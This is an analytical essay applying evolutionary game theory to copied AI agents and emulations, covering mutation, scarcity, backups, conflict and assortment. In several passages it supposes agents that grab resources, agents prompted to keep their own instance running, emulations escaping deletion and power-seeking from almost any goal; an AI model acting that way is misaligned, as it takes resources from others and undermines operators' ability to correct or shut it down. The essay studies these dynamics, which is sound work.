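Copying errors can also change which type wins. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this in Avida, the system of self-copying programs. When an Avida program miscopies an instruction, a random one replaces it (*The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*). The researchers took 40 ancestral programs and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once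 the rate was high enough.

The slower programs won because mutations harmed them less. Caltech's account of the work places the faster programs on a high, narrow peak, where a small step in any direction leads to a steep fall, and the slower ones on a lower, flatter peak, hence the name "survival of the flattest". Suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1, but only 60% of the fast program's copies work, compared with 95% of the slow program's. The fast program then leaves 0.9 working copies and the slow one 0.95. With exact copying, the fast program would leave 1.5 and the slow one 1, so the fast program would win.

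Exact copying therefore removes the advantage of being robust to copying errors. This could matter for cooperation if, for example, many wordings of a prompt produce agents that share, but only one precise wording produces agents that are good at grabbing resources. Copying errors would then favour sharers, and exact copying would remove that advantage. Nobody knows whether real prompts follow this pattern, and Wilke and colleagues measured copying speed, not cooperation.

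### How variation returns

Selection among exact copies would eventually leave only one type if no new variation appeared. But fine-tuning, edited prompts and inherited memories keep adding it, and a company may also redesign an agent from scratch. In the Price equation, Δz represents changes between an agent and its successors, so the transmission term can be large even when every file is copied exactly.

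*Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) studied such a case with mutation set to zero. Its simulated individuals live on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, where they rest, harvest a local resource or divide. Each learns during its life which action works best in which situation, and its offspring can inherit part of what it has learned. A population counted as established once it filled at least 95% of the grid in five successive samples.

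All 20 populations with inherited learning became established, after an average of 2,290 rounds. The researchers compared them with populations that inherited random changes of the same size. When these changes could fall anywhere in an individual's table of preferences, at most 2 of 20 populations became established, but many of the changes affected situations that could never occur. When the researchers confined the changes to the situations that the parent's learning had affected, 18 of 20 populations became established. The average time was then about 7,160 rounds, counting the two failed runs at the limit of 20,000. Inherited learning clearly made populations establish faster, but a comparison with only the unconfined changes would have greatly exaggerated its effect on whether they established at all.

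Lo and Zhao calculate how much time inherited learning can save. In their model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing an action matches that action's chance of success. If one action's chance of success rises permanently from 50% to 80%, a lineage that already chooses it 80% of the time grows about 21% faster per generation than one that still chooses it half the time. If the faster lineage starts as one in a thousand, selection needs roughly 36 generations to make it common, and about twice as many if it starts as one in a million. But if the slower lineage can learn, and passes on enough to close a fifth of its remaining gap to 80% in each generation, only 11% of the gap is left after ten generations, however rare the faster lineage was.

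Agents that test several versions of themselves can improve faster still. In the most favourable case Lo and Zhao consider, each version closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from none to all of it, and keeping the best of nine closes 90% on average. But if the evaluator scores versions against a mistaken target, testing more of them moves the agents to that target sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

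Developers could use the same route to protect cooperation. In the half-and-half company, retraining one in twelve new grabbers as sharers each week would exactly cancel the grabbers' gain. Retraining at least one in six would eventually eliminate them. A rare grabber leaves 1.2 times as many copies as a sharer, and 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, so retraining one in six brings grabbers to their error threshold. This works only if the company can identify the grabbers and is willing to retrain its best earners.

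Skills can also move between lineages. Lo and Zhao describe a system of roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics in 2026. The agents shared intermediate findings and built on one another's promising results. If company agents shared their methods in this way, a sharer could read a grabber's notes and learn to seize slots. Grabbing would then spread even if the grabbers' lineage did not grow, and counting weight files would not reveal it. Sharing could spread in the same way.

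In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson expects human-like digital minds to take many of their values from the culture around them, as people do, so exact copying would not keep those values fixed. He also expects their cultures to change much faster than human ones and to face stronger selection, because competition could push their wages down to subsistence. His argument is speculative and concerns human-like minds, but current agents also take in text from other agents and from their users.

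### The speed of selection

Cheap copying also shortens the generations. If one type leaves 10% more copies than the rest, each generation multiplies the ratio between them by 1.1. To go from 1 in 1,000 to 99% of the population, that ratio must rise from 1:999 to 99:1, a factor of 98,901. The number of generations is

ln(98,901) / ln(1.1) ≈ 121

A change that takes about 120 generations would take humans about 3,000 years, at 25 years per generation, and digital agents five days, at one hour per generation. Shulman and Bostrom write that population changes that would take humans centuries could fit into a fraction of one lifetime.

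More than half of the 121 generations pass before the favoured type reaches 50%. A type that starts as one in a million needs only 73 more generations than one that starts as one in a thousand. An operator can skip most of this wait by launching many copies at once, which no animal with a useful mutation can do. Launching many copies also makes the outcome depend less on luck. By Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, a single mutant's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage, so a lone agent with a 10% advantage would fail about four times in five.

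Five days is close to a lower limit. Copying a file may take minutes, but selection can't act on a difference in earnings before that difference appears. If the company needs a week to find out which agents earn more, the same change takes 121 weeks, or about two years and four months. With hourly generations on a full cluster, the company would also have to delete old agents every hour to make room for new ones. The same calculation applies to a cooperative type if it has the 10% advantage.

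## How do scarcity, disaster and conflict differ for digital agents?

Fast or slow, selection favors the disposition that leaves more copies. Among organisms, hardship has often determined which one does, and biologists have found conditions in which shortage, mass death and even war help cooperators spread. But these findings depend on dead organisms staying dead and their replacements taking time to grow. Neither condition holds for an agent that its owner can restore from a backup or copy in minutes.

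### Scarcity

The Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin proposed that harsh conditions favour animals that help one another. Smaldino, Schank and McElreath (2013) tested this idea in a simulation in *Increased Costs of Cooperation Help Cooperators in the Long Run*. Agents moved around a space and played a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for energy. They also used energy at every step to stay alive. Raising the amount they used hurt cooperators at first, because exploited agents ran out of energy sooner. Over time, populations died out wherever cooperators were scarce, and in the surviving groups cooperators mostly met each other. In the long run, there were more cooperators when staying alive took more energy.

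*Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* (Smaldino, Newson and colleagues, 2013) got a similar result from a model closer to human life. Helpers gave much of what they gathered to the children of their family group, and freeloaders gave far less. Children learned from the adults around them, so a child in a family with 70% helpers had a 70% chance of becoming one. Helpers became more common when children needed more resources. But when conditions varied from year to year, groups could survive with fewer helpers. In the model, helping was a disadvantage only for women of childbearing age, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

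Evidence from real animals is more mixed. In some species, individuals help raise young that are not their own, which is called cooperative breeding. Shen and Rubenstein (2026), in *Climate, cooperation and social evolution*, describe the paradox that this behaviour emerges both in harsh, unpredictable environments and in stable, benign ones. So scarcity may be one route to cooperation, but it isn't the only one.

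Digital agents can create scarcity because they copy themselves so easily. An agent that doubles every day becomes 1,048,576 agents in 20 days. If the available hardware has room for exactly that many, there are 1,024 places for each agent on day 10, 32 on day 15, two on day 19 and one on day 20. Ten times as much hardware would fill up less than three and a half days later.

Owners could build more hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect them to do so as long as its output covers the cost. They also explain how this could push pay down. Owners profit from adding a copy whenever it earns more than it costs to run, but each new copy competes for the same work, so pay falls until the last one earns only enough to cover its machine and electricity. Hanson made this argument about uploaded minds, which are software copies of human brains. Pay would fall this far even if most minds refused to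 work for so little, because employers could copy a few willing ones until they filled every job.

Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind need not suffer from disease, pollution or ageing, and that its living costs would probably be far below a human's. A digital agent at subsistence could therefore have everything it needs to work well, without anything like hunger. But it would have nothing to spare, so giving up even a small amount of its resources to help a neighbour could get it shut down.

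### Does digital scarcity protect cooperators?

Scarcity caused by copying would favour cooperators on crowded computers only if other conditions also held, as the model in *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (2025) shows. Two agents meet repeatedly, and each either always cooperates or always defects. An agent that earns less than a survival cost M in any round leaves the game for good, and its partner then has nobody to play with.

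In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, M = 1 and ten rounds, two cooperators each earn 2 per round, survive and finish with 20. A defector that meets a cooperator earns 3 in the first round, but the cooperator gets −1 and drops out, so the defector finishes with 3. A rare defector in a population of cooperators therefore does far worse than everyone else, and unconditional cooperation is an ESS.

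If the owner instead restores the victim from a backup after every round, the defector earns 3 ten times. It finishes with 30, compared with 20 for a cooperator, and defection invades. The general condition for cooperation to be stable is

x/z > T/R

where x is the expected number of rounds that two cooperators play together, z is the expected number that a defector spends exploiting a cooperator, T is the payoff for exploiting and R is the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the example, T/R is 1.5 and x is 10, so exploitation must last fewer than 6.7 rounds on average. A victim with a 90% chance of surviving each round lasts about 6.5 rounds, which is just short enough. With a 95% chance it lasts about 8, and cooperation is no longer stable. Even imperfect backups can therefore remove the protection.

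Quick replacement can also weaken the protection that scarcity gives cooperation. The defector in the model loses because it ruins its only partner, but on a busy cluster the operator may replace that partner with a new copy within minutes, giving the defector another victim. The protection is also weaker in larger groups, where other cooperators can keep a victim alive while a defector goes on exploiting it. Nor does scarcity help cooperation get started in this model, because a lone cooperator among defectors scores −1 while they score 0.

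### What could keep resources plentiful

Pay need not fall to subsistence if someone controls who may copy. A company that limits its cluster to 100 agents can give each of them as much computing time as it likes. The limit has to apply to everyone who holds the weights, because a single unrestricted owner could start the doubling again. Payments to poor agents can't replace this limit. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if agents can turn income into copies, their claims on such payments become practically insatiable.

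Another possibility is to make each lineage support its copies from its own resources, and to protect its property from the others. Suppose two lineages own 1,000 places each. The first runs ten agents with 100 places each, and the second runs 1,000 agents with one each. The first lineage stays rich as long as nobody takes its machines. But 99% of all the agents are at subsistence, because the lineage that copies most has most of the agents.

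Limiting the number of agents does not end their competition for hardware either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an agent can also use extra hardware to run faster, and at low speeds the benefit is nearly proportional to the hardware. One agent could therefore use 1,000 places without copying itself. In the company example, grabbers displaced sharers even though there were never more than 100 agents. A limit on copying can prevent poverty, but the rule for filling the places still determines which disposition spreads.

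### Disaster

Disasters can favour cooperation by leaving only a few survivors to start the next population. Biologists call this a population bottleneck. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, studied *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can form a mat on the surface of a liquid, where it gets more oxygen. The cells that build the mat produce a polymer, which slows their growth. Mutants that produce none avoid this slowdown and can still live in the mat, but they weaken it.

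Brockhurst started 24 populations from four strains of mat-builders. Every four days for 16 days, he moved a sample of each population to a fresh tube and left the rest behind. The samples came in six sizes, from about 1,000 cells to about 100 million. Free-riders ended up more common in the populations with larger samples (P = 0.027). The effect was modest, with sample size accounting for about 15% of the variation in the cooperators' share and the founding strain for about a third. Earlier work with the same bacterium had found that cooperation did best when disasters were moderately frequent. Very rare disasters gave free-riders time to accumulate, and very frequent ones left too few cells for a mat to be worthwhile.

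A small group of founders can include no defectors. If 1% of a population defects, ten randomly chosen founders have about a 90% chance of including none, while 1,000 founders almost certainly include some. But a small group can also consist entirely of defectors, and on average sampling leaves their share unchanged. Cooperators gain because the new populations differ from one another, and those with more cooperators can then grow faster. *Impact of horizontal gene transfer on emergence and stability of cooperative virulence* describes both all-cooperator and all-defector populations of *Salmonella*, which cooperates by causing inflammation in the gut. Mice infected with a single cooperative clone developed inflammation, and mice infected with a single defecting clone did not.

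Bottlenecks favour only some kinds of cooperation. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) studied four cooperative traits in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. They passed on either 1% or 15% of each population from each life cycle to the next, for ten cycles. The tighter bottleneck favoured cooperative growth and preserved the bacterium's ability to form spores together, but it selected against hunting and germination. In the samples they tested for germination, all the spores from the 15% group sprouted within four hours, and none from the 1% group did.

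An operator who fills a cluster with copies of one saved agent creates a tighter bottleneck than either Brockhurst or Kalathera and colleagues used, without a disaster. If the saved agent is a sharer, every agent on the cluster starts as a sharer. The operator can choose the founder, whereas bacterial founders survive by chance. If the founder were chosen at random, the bottleneck would help sharing only if there were several clusters and the more productive ones expanded.

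### What backups and identical copies change

Some disasters favour cooperators even without a bottleneck, because cooperators cope better with bad times. According to *Stochasticity and non-additivity expose hidden evolutionary pathways to cooperation*, cooperators can spread even if they never reproduce more than others on average, provided they do relatively well when the population is shrinking. For example, social weavers, a type of bird, need more helpers at the nest when rain is scarce.

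Suppose cooperators multiply by 1.9 in a good year and 0.55 in a bad year, while defectors multiply by 2.1 and 0.4. Defectors have the higher average, 1.25 against 1.225. But if the two types start equally common, cooperators make up about 55% of the population after one good year and one bad year, because 1.9 × 0.55 is larger than 2.1 × 0.4.

For software agents, the effect of a bad year depends on how the owner recovers from it. Suppose the bad year is an outage, and agents that help each other are more likely to keep running. If the owner refills the cluster by copying the survivors, the cooperators keep their gain. If the owner instead restores every agent from a backup made just before the outage, the cluster returns to its mix after the good year, when 47.5% of agents were cooperators. This undoes the selection that favoured cooperators during the outage.

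Backups work best against accidents that strike agents separately, such as a failed disk. Identical agents can also share a flaw that makes them all fail together, and an agent restored from backup will still have it. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of one fails per year, whether or not the failures are linked. But the chance of all 100 failing in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰ if the failures are independent, and 1 in 100 if they all come from one shared flaw.

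If the flaw is in an agent's behaviour, a message that tricks one sharer into giving away all its slots will probably work on its exact copies too. Sharing could then disappear in a day if every sharer belongs to one lineage, even when sharers had been earning more than grabbers. Using two independently built models for the sharers, each with a 1% risk of such a failure, would cut the chance of losing both to 1 in 10,000. The drawback is that the models would also differ in other ways, which gives selection more variation to act on.

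### Conflict between groups

Altruism and war may have evolved together. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) studied parochial altruism, which combines helping one's own group at a personal cost with hostility towards outsiders. Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 people in conditions meant to resemble those of early human foragers. Each person could be altruistic or not, and parochial or tolerant, and only parochial altruists fought.

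In every generation, each group met another. Tolerant members of both groups gained from peaceful meetings. Hostility was more likely when there were more parochial people, and it was more likely to turn into war when one side had many more fighters. A war killed 14% of the fighters on both sides. If one group won, some of the losing group's other members also died, and the winners' offspring replaced the dead.

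In Choi and Bowles's simulations, altruism and parochialism each put people at a disadvantage within their own group. The traits could last only together, because groups with many parochial altruists tended to win wars. The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. War then killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of an estimate based on archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found genes like those in the model, and that teaching can override parochial attitudes.

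War favours fighters in Choi and Bowles's model because the winners' offspring replace the dead. When they raised the losses among the losers' civilians, parochial altruists became more common. If a defeated cluster of agents is restored from backup on its own machines, it leaves no vacancies for the winners' copies, and the reward for fighting shrinks. If the winners keep the machines, the losers can't run or copy themselves, which has the same effect on selection as their deaths, even if their files are intact.

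Easy copying could strengthen or weaken this process. In the simulations, larger groups and more migration made groups more alike, which reduced war. Agents that move freely between clusters would have the same effect, but filling each cluster with copies of one agent would make the clusters more different. Copies may also be more willing than human fighters to sacrifice themselves for one another. The simulated foragers could go from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Choi and Bowles did not model software, but 200 generations of agents would take about eight days if each lasted an hour, or nearly four years if each lasted a week.

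### Fights between individual agents

The Hawk–Dove game shows how backups affect fights between individuals. Let p be the share of Hawks in the population, with V again the value of the prize and C the cost of an injury. Subtracting a Dove's average payoff from a Hawk's gives

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V − (1 − p)V/2 = (V − pC)/2

This is zero when p = V/C. Hawks do better than Doves and spread when they are rarer than that, and decline when they are more common. When V is at least as large as C, Hawks take over completely.

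Suppose the prize is worth 10 and an injury means a loss of 20. Half the population then plays Hawk. If victims can restore themselves from backup, so that an injury means a loss of only 5 in time and recent memories, Hawks take over. The figures here and in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured V or C for real agents.

| Value of the prize (V) | Cost of an injury (C) | Share of Hawks | Average payoff |
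|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 0.6 |

Reducing the harm of an injury from 20 to 5 leaves the average payoff at 2.5. Each injury does a quarter as much harm, but fights are four times as common because every meeting is now between two Hawks. Reducing the harm only to 10 would lower the average payoff to zero. An all-Dove population would get 5 each, but with a prize of 10, a Hawk can invade it at all three levels of harm.

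Copying can also make the prize smaller, because agents don't need to fight over a file if each can have its own copy. Suppose that 8 of the 10 units come from a dataset that both agents can copy, and only 2 come from an hour on a processor. The agents then fight over only the 2. If an injury takes away 5 units, Hawks fall from 100% to 40% of the population. Some Hawks remain because the agents can't both use the same processor hour. Some information is worth fighting over even though it can be copied. A trading strategy, for instance, may lose its value once a competitor has it.

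The share of Hawks is V/C, so it falls only if copying reduces the prize, V, by a larger proportion than backups reduce the harm from fighting, C. Operators can also deter Hawks with a penalty. If every agent that plays Hawk loses F, a lone Hawk among Doves gets V − F, while the Doves get V/2. A penalty above V/2 therefore keeps Hawks out, even when fighting does no harm. This works only if the operator can detect Hawks and restoring them from backup does not cancel the penalty.

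### Must an agent evolve to seek dominance?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people fear AI because they wrongly expect it to resemble evolved creatures. They wrote that AI never needed to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others.

Evolution does not always produce domination, even in simple models. Half the population plays Dove when V is 10 and C is 20, and parochial altruists are rare in the peaceful state that Choi and Bowles found. The claim's more serious weakness is that it concerns where agents came from, while selection can begin after people have built them. In a population of 999 Doves and one Hawk, with V at 10 and C at 5, the Hawk gets 10 per meeting and the Doves get about 5. The Hawk's descendants take over, even though none of the Doves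 has an ancestor that ever fought. A new prompt or further training may have produced the Hawk, which needs no instinct or wish to dominate as long as it takes the prize.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss this reply, which they associate with Hendrycks, and another that does not involve selection. The second reply is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. If so, a power-seeking agent could appear without any past or future evolution. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside and concentrate on selection.

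Boudry and Friederich argue that the effect of selection depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding, and developers could do the same with AI systems. Later selection for dominance is therefore avoidable but still possible. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army might want aggressive AI. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time. Under those conditions, starting without an evolved survival instinct would offer little protection.

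## Do copies of the same agent cooperate?

Copies here are running instances with the same weights and prompt. Operators often run many copies of one agent side by side, so most of an agent's neighbours may be copies of it. The defectors and Hawks that took over in the earlier examples met their partners at random. But if sharers mostly meet each other, most of what they give away goes to other sharers, and grabbers have fewer chances to take it.

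### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out how closely related two animals must be for helping to spread between them. The same condition follows from assortment alone. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a fraction x cooperates. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. In the donation game, the average payoffs are:

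- Cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
- Defector: b(1 − r)x

Subtracting the second from the first leaves rb − c, so cooperators gain on defectors when

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule. The condition doesn't depend on the fraction x, so it is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3, the same threshold that Lichocki and colleagues found when agents leave copies in proportion to their scores.

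*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines r as a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one, so r can be measured in a real population. Suppose half of all agents cooperate and the operator has divided the agents between two racks of equal size. Cooperators make up 80% of one rack and 20% of the other, and agents meet at random within their rack. A cooperator meets another cooperator 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and a defector meets one 32% of the time, so r is 0.36. In families, r is the relatedness between two individuals. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) shows that r is 1/2 for full siblings who each take a trait from one parent at random.

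| How partners meet (half the population cooperates) | r | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Within racks, 70% and 30% cooperators | 0.16 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| Within racks, 80% and 20% cooperators | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| As siblings do | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Only with exact copies | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When agents meet only exact copies of themselves, the rule reduces to b > c, so help can spread whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. *Kin Selection in the RNA World* applies the same reasoning to early self-copying molecules, which evolve cooperation more readily if identical molecules are likely to interact.

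Cooperation in the racks is less secure than it appears from the table. In the rack with 80% cooperators, a defector earns 2.4 and a cooperator 1.4. Defectors do worse overall only because most of them are in the other rack, where few agents cooperate. If each rack fills its empty places with copies of its own agents, the share of defectors rises in both. Cooperation then lasts only if something keeps renewing the difference between the racks.

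The simple rule also assumes that each cooperator adds the same benefit. This is false when, for example, a job needs four agents, because the first three produce no benefit until the fourth joins. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) adds terms to the rule to cover such cases.

### Identical code, separate interests

An exact copy of a grabber is also a grabber, so the copies will seize one another's slots. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, which compares lineages. At r = 1, a lineage of sharers gains more per agent than a lineage of grabbers, but selection cannot favour sharers on a cluster that has none.

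Copies can also compete when each has a goal about itself. Suppose an agent is prompted to keep its own instance running for as long as possible. Two copies have the same prompt, but "its own instance" refers to a different program for each. If only one processor slot is left, both will try to take it. Two copies prompted to clear the company's queue would not compete for the slot, because the goal is served whichever of them uses it. Cooperation is even less certain when copies have only their weights in common, because one may be prompted to share resources and another to seize them.

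An agent that cares only about its own future can still have a reason to prevent this conflict before it is copied. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) distinguishes an agent's "copy-descendants", the later copies made from it, from its "copy-siblings", which come from the same original. Suppose A is about to create B and C, and cares equally about both. If B can later give up 1 unit so that C gains 3, A wants B to do so, because its descendants would gain 2 in total. But B will refuse if it cares only about itself and its own descendants. A would therefore prefer to change its descendants in advance so that they care about one another.

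### Shulman's argument for superorganisms

Shulman thought competition would take this much further among emulations, the software copies of human brains that Hanson calls uploaded minds. He argued that selection would produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Shulman first argues that an owner could gain by deleting copies. People work much better when they are rested and undistracted, so an owner could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. He estimated that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks shorter than about an hour. An owner could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best as a template for the next generation and delete the rest. Copies would also be more loyal, because the owner could test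 one saved copy exhaustively and replace each working copy before its experiences changed its values.

These methods depend on copies that accept deletion, since an emulation that cared mainly about itself would try to escape. Shulman pointed out that some people already hold views that might make them willing to be deleted. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's backup as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Shulman acknowledged that the survey question concerned only whether a person continues in a later copy, so it shows less about whether a copy would sacrifice itself for another copy.

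Competition then spreads the willingness to be deleted. Once copying has pushed pay down to the cost of running a mind, emulations can't afford higher hardware prices. If a lineage that accepts deletion does 20% more work on the same hardware, it can offer up to 20% more for machines, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer afford to run. A country could ban the practice, but Shulman expected a country without a ban to grow faster and perhaps overtake it militarily. He concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition.

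Willingness to die is an advantage only where agents can resist, escape or bargain, because an operator who can delete any agent at will gets the same savings from unwilling copies.

### Hanson's reply

In a blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson agreed that copies of one intensively trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to work together, but he saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. Values tend to be closely aligned within one brain or a small team, and much less so across a species or a nation. Hanson also doubted that coordination requires shared values, since agents that want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly.

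His point about innovation weakens Shulman's case the most. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved copy loses what its members learned. If the saved copy does each job only 80% as well as a specialist would, a rival group of specialists gets 25% more work from the same number of agents, which would outweigh the 20% advantage in the example above.

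A superorganism could respond by saving a separate copy for each speciality, and Shulman allowed for new snapshots after a copy had learned something. But the specialists would then differ from one another, and the group would have to check that they still shared its aims. Hanson expected such checks to take a lot of work, because a mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it.

He also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for itself. Owners would already need property rights to stop theft by other lineages, so applying them within a lineage would add little cost.

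This assumes that someone enforces the contracts. A copy that accepted the terms yesterday may have a strong reason to break them when its money runs out. Hanson conceded that selection would somewhat favor minds that accept such deals peacefully, but he thought this selection would be far weaker than full devotion to a superorganism would require. He makes a good case that cheap copying does not necessarily lead to a world-sized superorganism. His objections are weaker against small groups of copies that readily give up members. No emulations exist to study, so nobody can measure how large such groups would become.

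### Tags and secret handshakes

An operator can create assortment directly by placing copies next to each other. Agents that mix with strangers need some way to recognise their own type, such as a tag, a visible mark that goes with a disposition. The extreme case is the green-beard effect, an idea that *Extended inclusive fitness theory* credits to Hamilton. It is named after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that Hamilton's rule still applies when the helpers aren't relatives, because a green beard can raise r above zero. Two agents from unrelated lineages could therefore help each other if both had the tag and the disposition.

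The economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) how a tag could let cooperation invade. His "secret handshake" is a signal that costs nothing. A handshaker gives the signal, cooperates with anyone who gives it back and defects against everyone else. But a forger can give the signal and defect anyway. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the agent named in the left-hand column are:

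| | Partner is a handshaker | Partner is a forger | Partner is a plain defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshaker | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Forger | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a population of plain defectors, everyone earns 0. A few handshakers earn 0 against the defectors and 2 against each other, so they spread even when partners meet at random. Once handshakers are common, a single forger earns 3 against them while they earn 2 against each other, so forgers take over. Robson's abstract accordingly describes the better outcome in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma as temporary.

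Cooperators can come back with a new handshake that the forgers do not know. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studied the resulting cycles of cooperation and defection. As mutation becomes extremely rare, the population in their model cooperates half the time on average. In their simulations with more frequent mutation, cooperation could last for long periods, especially when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and the gain from cheating was small.

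Easy copying probably shortens the cooperative part of the cycle. A green-bearded animal becomes a forger only if a mutation removes the helping but leaves the beard. A software tag may be just a phrase in a prompt, and someone who obtains one leaked prompt can put that phrase into 10,000 defectors the same afternoon. The cooperators must then get a new phrase to every genuine member without another leak. A cryptographic key is much harder to guess, but it proves only that an agent holds the key. If someone copies a cooperator along with its key and retrains the copy to defect, the key still works. Agents that can check each other's code have a more direct way to test whether another agent will cooperate.

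Imperfect recognition can be enough to sustain cooperation. Theodore Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* extends the mathematics of assortment to players who choose partners using partly informative cues. As an illustration, suppose that half the agents cooperate, that 90% of cooperators and 20% of defectors pass some test, and that agents who pass pair with one another, as do agents who fail. Cooperators then meet cooperators about 75% of the time, and defectors meet them about 25% of the time. The difference, r, is about 0.5, well above the 1/3 that cooperators need.

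If forgery raises the defectors' pass rate to 60%, r falls to 0.12 and cooperation declines. The break-even pass rate is about 34%, so the test can let through a fair number of forgers. But selection favours the defectors that pass, so the pass rate will tend to rise unless someone keeps improving the test.

### Partly Kantian preferences

The agents in these examples have fixed strategies. More capable agents might work out what to do from their preferences, in which case selection acts on the preferences. Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would last if agents could not see one another's and met their own type with a given degree of assortment, r. They found that selection favours agents that maximise

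u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

x is the agent's own strategy, y is its partner's and π is the payoff. The first term represents ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff the agent would get if its partner used the same strategy, which reflects Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules you could want everyone to follow. The weight κ (kappa), which Alger and Weibull call the degree of morality, runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for a purely Kantian one. Under some technical conditions, agents with κ = r resist invasion by any type that behaves differently.

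The proof depends on the average payoff of a rare newcomer, which meets its own type with probability r and established agents the rest of the time. If the newcomer plays x and established agents play y, its average payoff is (1 − r) π(x, y) + r π(x, x). Established agents with κ = r already maximise this quantity, so no newcomer can do better than they do.

In the donation game, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses (1 − κ)c in the first term and gains κ(b − c) in the second, a net change of κb − c. Since κ equals r, the agent cooperates when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule, even though it acts on preferences instead of following a fixed strategy.

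Where benefits do not simply add up, cooperation can increase gradually with κ. Alger and Weibull give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent gets 7 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for being exploited. Agents always defect when κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperate when it is 2/3 or more. Between those values, they choose at random and are more likely to cooperate as κ rises.

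Assortment favours peacefulness too. In the Hawk–Dove game, these agents play Hawk with probability

(1 − κ)/(1 + κ) × V/C

up to a maximum of 100%. With a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 20, Hawk play falls from 50% at κ = 0 to 17% at κ = 1/2, and to nothing at κ = 1. If backups reduce the cost of an injury to 5, it falls from 100% to 67% at κ = 1/2. Assortment can therefore offset part of the extra fighting that backups encourage.

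Alger and Weibull take the way agents meet as given and exclude both partner choice and mimicry, so their result does not show that cooperation can survive forgers. The preferences that selection favours also suit only the conditions in which they evolved. A fully Kantian agent does well in a cluster of its own copies because it cooperates whatever its partner does. If an operator moves it to an open market full of defectors, it will keep cooperating and lose 1 at every meeting.

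### What holds back cheats inside a group

A group that begins with one agent may not stay uniform. The cells of an animal's body usually descend from a single fertilised egg, yet some become cancerous. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how mutations can make cells keep dividing despite signals to stop, which harms the body. If further training altered an agent so that it exceeded its copying quota, it would harm a cluster in a similar way.

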